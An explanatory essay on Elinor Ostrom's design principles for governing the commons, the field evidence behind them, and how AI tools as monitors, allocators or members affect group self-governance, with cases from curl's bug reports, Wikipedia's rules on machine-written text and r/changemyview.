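# Ostrom's Design Principles for the Commons and AI in Group Decision Making

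## Shared resources, Ostrom's eight principles and the roles AI can take

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how fishers, farmers and herders govern the resources they share. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined communities that had kept pastures, forests and irrigation canals productive for generations, and identified eight features that their institutions tend to have, which she called design principles. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this research.

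The communities largely governed themselves, meaning that their members made, monitored and enforced most of their own rules. Groups that make decisions together now hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence. Software detects violations, applies penalties, divides money or water, drafts statements that a divided group might accept, and sometimes takes part as a member. Ostrom's principles describe who does such work in groups that last, so they suggest when a tool might help a group govern itself and when it might make the group less able to. A tool's success may also have a simpler explanation, such as its accuracy or the fact that somebody paid for work that members used to do for free.

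### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's finding

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and one person's use of it leaves less for others. Fisheries have both properties, as do some things people build, such as Ostrom's examples of bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers. The stock (the fishing ground) is distinct from the units people take out of it (the fish). One boat's catch is gone for everybody else, but a repaired canal serves every irrigator on it, including those who didn't help repair it. Users are therefore tempted to take too much and contribute too little. The word "commons" is broader and covers the resource, the group that uses it and the rules that govern its use.

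In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, part of an essay published in *Science* in December 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons the same way, so they all keep adding animals.

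Suppose five people share a small lake that holds 100 fish, and the fish left after each harvest double before the next one, up to a maximum of 100. If each person takes 10, 50 fish remain and double back to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If one person takes 20 just once, only 40 fish remain, and the lake recovers to 80. The group can then take only 40 fish a round, or 8 each, without further decline. The person who took 20 gained 10 extra fish but loses 2 in each later round, which cancels the gain after five rounds. By then, each of the other four has also lost 10 fish without having gained any.

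The group loses 10 fish a round because of the extra catch, and the offender bears a fifth of that loss, which is Hardin's fraction. If nobody punishes the offence, it benefits any user impatient enough to value a fish next round at less than five-sixths of a fish today, even if the rounds never end. Ostrom makes the same point about patience in real fisheries. Local fishers hope that their children will work the same water, while the operators of large trawlers can move along the coast when the fish run out. Repeated cheating does much more damage than a single lapse. If one user takes 20 fish every round while the others keep to 10, the lake is empty in the third round.

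The group could also repair the damage from the single offence. If it takes only 30 of the 80 fish, 50 remain and the stock fully recovers. That harvest is 20 fish smaller than the usual 50. The loss is twice the 10 extra fish that the offender took, because those 10 would have doubled in the lake. To decide who goes without the 20 fish, the five need ways to find out what happened, agree on a remedy and enforce it.

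Hardin's calculation leaves all of that out, and Ostrom's objection starts with that omission. Policy writers of the time mostly concluded from the tragedy that either the state must take control of the resource or somebody must divide it into private property. Ostrom pointed to a third course, in which the users write their own contract and arrange to have it enforced.

One example is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. By the early 1970s its roughly 100 fishers were fighting, at times violently, over the best spots. After more than a decade of trial and error, members of the local cooperative had a system in which every licensed fisher drew lots for a named site and then moved along one site each day, so that everyone had an equal chance at the good ones. Nobody had to pay for guards, because a fisher whose turn it was at a productive site would be there early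 in the morning and would catch anyone who had slipped in. The few violations were small enough to settle in the coffeehouse.

Ostrom did not claim that users always manage this. The same book has a chapter on failures, and Ostrom writes that people may stay trapped because they cannot communicate, have no reason to trust one another, or face a powerful few who profit from the current situation. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that the original essay's biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged", and that a managed commons may work or fail. This narrows the dispute, but Hardin still recognised only two kinds of management, socialism and private enterprise, which leaves out arrangements like Alanya's.

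### The eight principles

The rules themselves varied too much from place to place to explain why some institutions lasted. Swiss villagers inherited grazing rights, while farmers in one Spanish irrigation district bought water by the hour at a Sunday auction. Ostrom therefore looked for regularities one step more general than the rules. In plain words they are:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
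2. The rules on taking fit local conditions and match what users must contribute.
3. Most people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start mild and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
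8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups link up into larger ones, in layers.

Ostrom's explanation for why these features help rests on a conditional promise. Each user is willing to keep the rules as long as most of the others do, since nobody wants to hold back while the rest help themselves. The promise therefore depends on users knowing what the others are doing, so monitoring is important in the theory, as is who does it. A farmer who watches the neighbours' sluice gates protects the whole canal and also learns whether it is still safe to comply. Earlier theorists had assumed that monitoring was only a burden to the person who did it, and expected nobody to volunteer. Ostrom found that people did volunteer, partly for this information and partly because well-made rules had made monitoring easy.

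Mild first penalties fit the same logic. A farmer who breaks a rule once during a bad week needs a reminder, and a heavy fine may only cause resentment. The sixth principle is needed because even simple rules are ambiguous. For example, a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal leaves unclear whether a ten-year-old counts as a person or four hours count as a day. If the group has no way to settle such questions, irrigators will soon send only children and old people to dig.

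Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that they were necessary conditions. The cases behind it had been chosen because they had endured, which is a poor basis for claiming that the principles made them last. Later field studies, though, have tested the list on many more cases, with broadly favourable results.

### Three levels of rules

The third and seventh principles depend on Ostrom's distinction among three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday use, such as who may take how much and when. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules.

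All three levels are visible in Alanya. The operational rule requires each fisher to move one site east every day from September to January, and one site west every day after that, when the fish reverse their migration. The collective-choice level is described in SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file that researchers at Arizona State University helped compile. The fishers meet in a coffeehouse each September to review the list of named sites and the order of rotation, and decide whether to endorse them. The list can change with circumstances. It had 34 sites for 37 boats in 1983 and 37 sites for 40 boats two years later. The constitutional level lies partly outside the town, in a national law that gives cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", a phrase the fishers interpreted loosely to justify their meeting. This level is the weakest of the three because the fishers'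 agreement is not legally binding and only about half of them belong to the cooperative.

Rules at higher levels are generally harder to change. In Ostrom's account, people who cannot reach those levels at all can only choose a strategy within rules that others have given them. Software often puts people in this position. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) applies the three levels to institutions that run on code, among them Amazon and Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, operational rules cover how to edit a page, collective-choice rules cover how to resolve conflicts, and a large body of policy specifies how policy itself changes. Amazon's constitutional level consists of the company's internal reviews. Frey and colleagues argue that the rigidity and precision of code give platform owners a new kind of power over users, and that polls and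 suggestion boxes do not amount to participation unless they have a formal place in the process of change. Their paper is about software in general, but an AI tool raises the same issue, because a group may discuss every setting the tool offers and still have no say over who can replace it.

### Five roles for AI

AI can enter a group's decisions in at least five roles, and one product may fill several of them.

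A monitor observes and reports, like a program that counts boats on satellite images and flags those in closed water. An enforcer acts on what someone has detected, like a sluice gate that shuts automatically when a farmer's turn ends. An allocator divides the resource, like a program that shares out a week's irrigation water by crop and soil moisture. In all three roles the software applies operational rules, though the allocator's formula is itself a rule that someone had to choose.

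The fourth role is at the collective-choice level, where people argue about what the rules should be, and AI can fill it as a mediator or a facilitator. An AI mediator turns members' written views into a proposed common statement, for example by reading residents' opinions on a parking scheme and drafting a text that most of them might sign. An AI facilitator intervenes in a live discussion without deciding its outcome, for example by inviting others to speak when two people have done most of the talking. The fifth role is that of a member, such as a software agent that holds a vote or a fishing quota and uses it on somebody's behalf. Researchers have also simulated whole fisheries made up of such agents.

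Ostrom's simple game about two herders sharing a meadow offers a useful test for an AI enforcer. The herders negotiate their own contract and hire an outsider to enforce only what they have agreed. If the fee is too high, they do not sign. Ostrom contrasts this with a regulator who sets the limits from a distance, often with poor information, and must then hire monitors and somehow make sure they do their job. An automated enforcer can fill either role. An automated sluice gate enforces the farmers' own agreement if they wrote the water schedule and can dismiss the supplier. If they did not write the schedule and cannot dismiss the supplier, the same gate running the same code acts as an outside regulator.

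### Budgets, reviewing time and discussions

Many groups that use AI share a public budget, the hours of volunteer reviewers, or the time and attention of people in a meeting, rather than fish or water. Budgets, volunteer hours, and meeting time and attention resemble a common-pool resource to different degrees.

| Resource | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Is it hard to keep people out? | Does overuse now shrink the later supply? |
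|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public budget | Yes | Not by nature; law sets who may claim | Seldom; taxes refill it |
| Volunteers' reviewing time | Yes | Yes, if anyone may submit work | Yes, if volunteers tire and leave |
| Discussion | Speaking time yes, ideas no | In an open forum yes, in a closed room no | Sometimes, through lost trust or patience |

Reviewing time comes closest to a natural shared resource such as a fishery. It has a stock (the people willing to review) and a flow (the hours they give), and too many submissions can shrink the stock. Anyone who uses AI to write submissions faster adds to the work without adding reviewers. The comparison fails because the stock consists of people, who, unlike fish, can bargain, set conditions or resign in protest. Reviewers are often users of the system as well.

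Like other shared resources, a public budget has to be divided among competing uses, but it is mostly not at risk of depletion. Money spent on a playground cannot be spent on a bus shelter, but a poor choice this year does not usually sharply reduce next year's revenue. Residents also seldom keep the money for themselves. They spend it on parks and crossings that their neighbours can use too, and a council normally makes the final decision. Ostrom's principles about making rules and about outside authorities should therefore apply to budgets better than those about monitoring how much each user takes.

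The comparison with a common-pool resource is weakest for discussion. Speaking time is scarce, because two people cannot usefully speak at once in a one-hour meeting. However many people hear an idea, though, it remains available, like the weather forecast that Ostrom gives as an example of something that is not a common-pool resource. A discussion can still fall into disorder or silence, and it still needs rules about who speaks and who decides. But any argument from fisheries to meetings is an analogy and needs its own evidence.

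### Strengthening or eroding a group

Judging a tool requires measuring both the resource outcome and group capacity. The resource outcome is what happens to the resource, the budget or the quality of the decision. Group capacity is the group's ability and willingness to monitor, settle disputes and change its rules, with or without the tool. A tool strengthens a group if it leaves this capacity higher than it would otherwise have been, and erodes the group if it leaves it lower. A tool that improves the resource without changing group capacity is useful but does not strengthen the group.

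The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the five users install a gate on the lake that limits each of them to 10 fish per harvest. The stock returns to 100 after every harvest, a perfect resource outcome. The users no longer need to watch one another, and after a while they stop meeting. Then the water warms, and the stock left after each harvest grows by half instead of doubling. The gate still enforces the old quota, because the users no longer meet to change it. The next harvest leaves 50 fish, which become 75. The one after that leaves 25, which become 37 or 38, too few to supply the five in the third round. A group that still met and counted the fish would have noticed the drop to 75, and could have kept the lake at that level by cutting the quota to 5 each.

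People may not need to keep their own capacity when a tool is cheap and reliable and conditions are stable, and they may have better things to do than patrol a lake. This argument is weaker when conditions change or the supplier withdraws. Ostrom describes what happened when governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over village forests that local people had long managed with restraint. The states issued elaborate regulations but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and low pay led foresters to take bribes. Because the takeover had displaced the villagers' own controls, forests with limited access became open to all, with disastrous effects. These cases involved no software, and a well-run AI monitor need not repeat the foresters' failures, but they are still instructive because the villagers lost their authority before the forests were damaged.

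A study that records only the catch during a tool's first season would miss such a sequence. It would also be a weak test of Ostrom's principles, since an accurate counter should improve the catch whoever controls it. To assess the group's capacity, researchers need to record how many violations members report themselves, how long disputes last, who comes to meetings, and whether the group has amended a rule. The most direct check is to switch the tool off for a while and see whether the members can still do the work.

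## How well the principles are supported by field studies

A fair test of Ostrom's principles needs many failures, and cases that Ostrom didn't choose. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected both. It scored 91 studies that had appeared since Ostrom's book on how far each supported the principles, from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Detailed field studies, statistical papers and syntheses all averaged 3.5 or more, while the nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33.

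The stronger evidence comes from 77 individual cases, each a place where one or more communities managed a resource. Cox and colleagues counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown of collective action. They also relied on the text to code the principles, entering a one if it showed that a principle was present, a zero if it showed that the principle was absent, and nothing if the text didn't mention it or was too vague. Three of the principles combine two conditions, so they split those, which gave eleven features to code.

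| Feature | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.63 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
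| Monitors are accountable | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

Phi measures how closely two yes-or-no variables go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. For accountable monitors there were 27 successes with them and 2 without, and 1 failure with them and 8 without. The calculation multiplies the two counts that fit the principle, subtracts the product of the two that do not, and divides by the square root of the row and column totals multiplied together:

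φ = (27 × 8 − 2 × 1) / √(29 × 9 × 28 × 10) = 214 / 270.3 ≈ 0.79

Every feature had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Only nested enterprises missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Nine of the eleven values in the table match those in the review by Cox and colleagues. The exceptions are the two halves of the second principle. The review gives 0.74 for local fit and 0.63 for matching benefits to contributions, but its own counts yield 0.63 and 0.82, so the printed figures appear to be a mistake. On the corrected numbers, matching benefits to contributions has the closest link to success, just ahead of accountable monitors, though only 22 cases had information on it.

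### What the monitoring figures imply for AI

The gap between 0.59 for having monitors and 0.79 for having accountable ones is the most useful result for judging AI. Ten of the failed groups had monitors, but the reviewers found only one failed group whose monitors answered to the users. If the pattern holds for software, whom a monitor answers to should matter more than whether there is one. A village that can inspect its camera's records, correct them and dismiss the supplier should do better than one whose identical camera reports to a ministry.

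Two forests in Nepal, which Cox and colleagues take from earlier fieldwork, differed in who paid and supervised the guards. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, and the users had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much from the Dhulikhel forest. But the municipality there had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Because the rules also fitted local life badly, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from how the guards were paid and supervised.

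The gap is also uncertain because only 38 of the 77 cases had enough information to judge accountability, and just nine of those were failures. If two of the failed groups classified as lacking accountable monitors actually had them, phi would drop from 0.79 to 0.62, almost the same as the figure for the presence of monitors alone.

Another reason for caution with software is that the findings on monitoring may depend on the incentives of human guards. Cox and colleagues suggest that guards may work poorly when they gain nothing from a healthier resource, and that supervision by the users corrects for this. A camera has no such incentives, although the people who service it and read its output might have a reason to overlook violations. Ostrom also valued monitoring because it tells users whether their neighbours are complying. That reason applies fully to a camera, provided that the users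 see the results.

### Which principles go together

Groups seldom have only one principle, so scoring the features one at a time can be misleading. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries). Under their stricter test, a case was a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users showed no serious conflict or distrust. Thirty-nine cases passed. The successes had 8.7 of the eleven features on average, and the failures had 4.3. Among groups with fewer than six features, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among groups with ten or eleven features, more than 80% succeeded for each type of resource.

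Baggio and colleagues looked for the combinations of principles that mattered using qualitative comparative analysis, which applies Boolean algebra to find the smallest sets of conditions that accompany an outcome. The method requires complete information, which only 27 cases had. Four combinations were associated with success. Most of them shared a core of clear limits to the resource, benefits that match contributions, accountable monitors and ways to settle disputes. Every combination also included five or six further features, always including clear membership, so successful groups had nearly all the features in place. Failed groups typically lacked rules suited to local conditions, benefits that match contributions, accountable monitors and graduated sanctions.

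Graduated sanctions look more important in this analysis than their phi of 0.40 would suggest, possibly because a scale of penalties achieves little unless somebody detects offences and people consider the rules fair. Accountable monitors appeared to matter more for forests and irrigation than for fisheries, but 13 of the 20 fishery cases had no information about them.

An AI tool usually changes one or two features of a group. If success depends on a cluster of features, a monitoring system should do little for a group that has no agreed membership and no way to settle disputes about what the system recorded, but it could do a lot for a group that lacks only monitoring. The evidence broadly supports this expectation, but not any exact list of features. When Baggio and colleagues filled the gaps in the 42 incomplete cases, first by assuming that every unmentioned feature was absent and then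 that it was present, the combinations linked to success changed.

### Problems with the evidence

The coding was difficult. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team behind the 69 cases worked. Usually three people read each case and answered 57 questions about it. Their agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Many scores were just above 0.65, a little below the 0.70 that researchers usually accept. Coders agreed most about boundaries and least about nested enterprises, where one team scored −0.27, worse than chance. Coders discussed their disagreements, a process that may have favoured whoever argued most forcefully. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, so the weak result for nested enterprises may partly reflect coders' difficulty in recognising the concept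 in a text.

Other errors may be less random, because Cox and colleagues followed an author's impression where it differed from their own. Someone who admires Ostrom's work might describe a successful village in terms of her principles, and someone who knows that a fishery collapsed will probably look for the institution it lacked. The 60 studies that set out to evaluate the principles were slightly less supportive (3.60) than the 31 that never mentioned them (3.97), which is the opposite of what admiration would produce. Hindsight could still affect both groups.

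Success is also hard to define. Ratajczyk and colleagues found that most cases covered too short a period to show whether management had lasted. Neither team measured group capacity separately from the resource outcome. The cases therefore show which groups were managing well, but little about whether those groups could adapt if conditions changed or they lost a monitor. One comparison that Cox and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring capacity. Among three groundwater systems, an irrigation community whose members measured the water themselves shared more information and was better prepared as a group than one that relied on figures from several outside authorities.

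The condition of a resource may also affect whether its users adopt the principles. Two statistical studies in the review, one of forests in the Indian Himalaya and one of 48 irrigation systems, found that groups with guards did better. A third, of 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, who wrote the third study, concluded that villagers hire guards and impose fines when their forest is already poor. Comparing villages with and without guards would then make guards look less effective than they are. The bias can also go the other way, because a prosperous fishery can afford wardens and meetings that a ruined one cannot. Studies of AI systems could have either bias, since a group might buy a system in desperation or because it has money to spare. Some later trials avoid the problem by assigning monitoring to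 communities at random.

### Fluid boundaries, local power and social ties

Critics also object to the emphasis on boundaries. Matthew Turner, who studied West African herders, argued that their boundaries are fluid and their rules of access open to political bargaining, while development workers expect a fixed community with a fenced-off resource. Frances Cleaver argued that this emphasis serves administrators who need to know whom to deliver goods to. Cox and colleagues reply that these critics mostly do not want open access. In the Sahel, for example, neighbouring herding groups share overlapping zones and negotiate entry case by case, which is still a way of deciding who may use the land.

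Ostrom apparently took a similar view. In the preface to *Remembering Elinor Ostrom* (Robson, Davidson-Hunt and colleagues, 2014), Aroha Te Pareake Mead recalls telling her that Māori tribes often share the land at the edges of their territories, and doubting that the first principle could apply. Mead concluded that the principles should be read "expansively", so that customary law can define a territory as well as a fence can. This reading is reasonable for people who want to use the principles, but it makes the principles harder to test, because if a negotiated overlap counts as a clear boundary, it is hard to say what would not.

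Critics concerned with local power object that a group may formally have the right institution while a few people control it. Cox and colleagues mention a Tanzanian village where residents belonged to an assembly with authority over grazing land, but it was ineffective and the grazing was badly managed. *Furthering critical institutionalism* (Cleaver and de Koning, 2015) describes unequal treatment at a village water point in Zimbabwe that a researcher would miss by simply recording that the rules were clear. Women related to the leading family could negotiate exceptions to the rules, while a poor woman quickly paid fees she could not afford, to protect her access and her reputation.

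Technology can hide such conflicts. Cleaver and de Koning describe Moroccan farmers who, to keep the peace in their irrigation system, proposed new types of canal gate instead of openly confronting their differences. The gates still favoured certain decisions over others. A group could adopt an AI allocator for the same reason, and its members would then find it harder to notice the choice about who gets less water.

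The most serious rival explanation is social ties. Cleaver found that villagers in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe would rather spend time reaching consensus than impose sanctions, and that the village that managed its water best also stood out for its farming, its other joint activities and its parties. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued more generally that people who depend on one another can both set up good institutions and look after a resource. If this is right, the principles would accompany success without causing it. Cox and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete but deny that this weakens the support they found. The correlations do stand, but on their own they cannot separate the effect of an accountable monitor from that of the close-knit village that appointed one.

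Cleaver (2001), in *Institutional Bricolage, Conflict and Cooperation in Usangu, Tanzania*, proposed instead that people piece institutions together from the customs and relationships they already have, a process called bricolage. In one example from Cleaver and de Koning, a women's savings group also collects the water charges. Bricolage explains why a new committee or app may turn into something its designers never intended, but it makes fewer definite predictions than the principles do.

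Agrawal objected in 2002 that Ostrom presents the principles as general features of success, regardless of circumstances such as the group's size or wealth. He and Jesse Ribot later argued, in a chapter of *Remembering Elinor Ostrom*, that the principles help people assess an existing commons but are too abstract for designing a new one. For example, local enforcement could mean that the guards live nearby, that households take turns, that the users wrote the enforcement rules, or that local money pays the wages. An AI monitor can meet some of these definitions but not others. Agrawal and Ribot still think the principles are useful for ruling out bad designs, such as penalties that shrink as offences get worse.

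After reviewing the literature, Cox and colleagues split three of the principles in two. They separated the two halves of the first and second principles, and divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource, with monitors who answer to the users in both cases. A satellite programme that measures tree cover therefore falls under a different heading from a camera that identifies whoever felled a tree. They also recommend treating the principles as probabilities and matching them to types of problem instead of applying them as a blueprint.

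### What would count as an explanation

The principles are loose enough that almost any result with an AI tool could seem to fit them afterwards. To claim that the principles explain a result, researchers need to make a prediction in advance, include a comparison case and rule out a rival explanation.

Suppose several irrigation associations are about to install sensors on their sluice gates. Before the sensors are switched on, researchers record their prediction that associations controlling their own sensors will have fewer violations, and that their members will keep reporting violations during a month when the sensors are off. In other associations, the district water office controls the sensors. Both groups use identical sensors and receive equal payments for maintenance, so neither accuracy nor paid labour can explain a difference between them. Assigning the arrangements by lot makes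 it unlikely that one group was friendlier to begin with. If both groups do equally well, the sensors' accuracy is enough to explain the result, and accountability has added nothing. Including a few associations without sensors would show whether the sensors help at all.

Few real cases will be this tidy, but comparing a group with a similar one, or with itself before the tool arrived, is still much more useful than listing the principles that a successful system happens to satisfy.

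Most attempts to apply the principles to digital settings produce such lists. *Governing online goods* (2022), a study of Minecraft, Reddit and World of Warcraft communities, notes that researchers had already applied them to Wikipedia's policies and to content moderation. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) uses them to reinterpret existing cases. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) sorts arrangements such as data cooperatives and shared computing into a grid of five kinds of resource by eight functions taken from the principles. Such a grid can show that a data trust has no procedure for disputes, but not that adding one would help.

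Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, come closer to testing the principles, because they also ask how well each system works. They examined ten articles on electronic waste and 53 email threads in which maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rejected proposed code. They conclude that the principles tend to appear where people successfully limit something harmful, such as waste or bugs. But the two cases differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one principle.

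Another weakness of formal models is that they can build in the principles instead of testing them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats the principles as rules that change the payoffs in a firm where people work alongside AI, with graduated sanctions as a worked example. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) goes further and writes the principles into the formula that simulated agents use to value their actions. An action scores higher the better it complies with each of eight rules, and lower the more likely it is to bring a sanction. If such agents cooperate, it is partly because the programmer rewarded them for it. A study by Hu, described in *Governance by Design* (2026), imagines AI "stewards" that manage shared resources through graduated sanctions and mutual monitoring, but it is speculative design, which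 explores possibilities without measuring them.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes the kind of comparison that these works lack, in which matched populations of AI agents would operate under different institutions so that differences in performance could be traced to the rules. Researchers can copy a population of agents exactly, which they can't do with a village, so they can rule out the effects of prior friendships and wealth far more easily. The results would apply first to groups of agents, and a claim about farmers or residents would still need a comparison among people.

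## Membership: who counts when software can take part

In the field studies, only 2 of the 24 groups without clear membership succeeded. Ostrom's explanation is that a boundary keeps the benefits of shared work with the people who do it. If farmers dig out a canal and strangers can then take the water, the farmers have little reason to dig again. Members also expect to deal with one another next season, so they can return favours and remember who cheated. In the lake example, a user who overfishes bears a fifth of the later loss, but a visitor who takes 20 fish and never returns bears none of it.

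Many online groups have no list of members. Anyone may send a correction to an encyclopedia or a bug report to a software project. For years, the effort involved kept the numbers manageable, and someone who had spent a weekend tracing a fault usually understood it. That effort acted as a boundary, so nobody needed to write one down. Language models removed the boundary by removing most of the effort.

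Reviewers' time is the scarce resource. Suppose a submission takes one minute to generate and thirty minutes to check. A reviewer can check 16 in an eight-hour day, so one sender can fill that day with 16 minutes of generating. If one submission in 20 is worth having, the reviewer spends ten hours checking for each good one, and the sender does none of that work.

### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with roughly 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, explained what a report of a security flaw costs the project. Each one occupies three or four of the seven people on the security team, for anything from half an hour to three hours each. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of work, and some of the team have only three hours a week for curl. About 5%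 of the reports in the first half of 2025 described a genuine vulnerability. The earlier rate was about one in six, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Even at the minimum of 1.5 hours a report, the cost of finding one genuine flaw had risen from 9 hours to 30.

Stenberg tried several ways of keeping careless senders out. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg began asking reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl had offered between $500 and $10,000 per flaw, but it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. A sender with a 1% chance of earning $500 could expect an average of $5 for a minute's work, so the reward had attracted people with no other interest in the project.

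The boundary principle predicts fewer careless reports once a project stops paying for reports, and this is what happened at curl. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%. But better tools explain this at least as well. When a reader asked what curl had done to raise the quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the project had changed nothing and the tooling had changed. People from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. The reward also cannot have been the only attraction, because a member of Stenberg's audience at a conference described a 600% increase in reports to a project that had never paid for any.

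Accurate reports turned out to make more work for the reviewers than junk. Stenberg (2026) reported in *The pressure* that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 in 24 hours, as many as had once arrived in two months. Reviewers can close a false report once they have refuted it, but a true one needs a patch, a search for when the fault first appeared and a public advisory. When curl received two reports a week and 5% were genuine, it had a vulnerability to fix about every ten weeks. At seven a week and 15%, it had about one every week.

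The shared resource, curl's code, improved while the group's capacity came under strain. Each confirmed fault led to a fix, and curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. But Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before, his wife had raised concerns about his hours, and he worried about his teammates.

curl's later changes were about protecting those people. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, an arrangement much like a closed fishing season, except that customers with paid support contracts still got service. From 26 October, it required reporters to file minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg expected each report to take just as much work, but hoped that more people would share it. The cost falls partly on curl's users, because attackers can read about a minor flaw before the repaired version is out. This response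 widened the group of reviewers instead of narrowing the group of senders, an option that Ostrom's fishers did not have, since an extra fisher on the water also takes fish.

In late October a curl maintainer also signed the project up for a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all, and found that the last had the problem backwards. Stenberg filed them over several days to spare the team, and may withdraw from the service if later batches are as trivial. This is a heavy load from one sender, but curl invited that sender, knows who it is and can end the arrangement.

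### Machine-written articles on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have tried to make machine-written articles as easy to remove as they are to generate. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports that in August 2025 editors allowed administrators to skip this discussion for articles with clear signs of unchecked machine text, such as a chatbot's leftover "Here is your article about…". In November editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

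That guideline did not cover machine-written additions to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that an editor, Ilyas Lebleu, proposed a broader one, and that the more than 40 editors who discussed it overwhelmingly supported it in March 2026. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles, and Lebleu warned that an AI agent can work around the clock. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing if it adds no content, and may use AI for a first translation if they know the language well enough to check it. Anyone may therefore still edit, within these limits on what they contribute.

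Enforcing such a rule after the fact is slow. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports newcomers to Wikipedia, ran a detection program on 3,078 articles created through its work since 2022, and the program flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the text of those articles, as described in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. A later rule, described on Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, lets editors undo the contributions of someone with an established history of AI use without reviewing each one. Anyone who restores the text must first check it and its sources.

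This reverses the imbalance in the thirty-minute example. Rejecting a doubtful passage now takes moments, and whoever wants to keep it has to check it. Sound contributions are lost along with bad ones unless somebody cares enough to rescue them. A mistaken accusation also does more harm than before, and people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's are the most exposed. The March guideline therefore warns editors against judging by style alone, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Editors tightened the rules repeatedly within about a year, which suggests that the early versions left reviewers with too much to do.

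### Undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

Machine-written text wasted reviewers' time at curl and Wikipedia. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, it weakened members' confidence that they were talking to one another. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum's rules prohibit bots and undisclosed AI-generated text.

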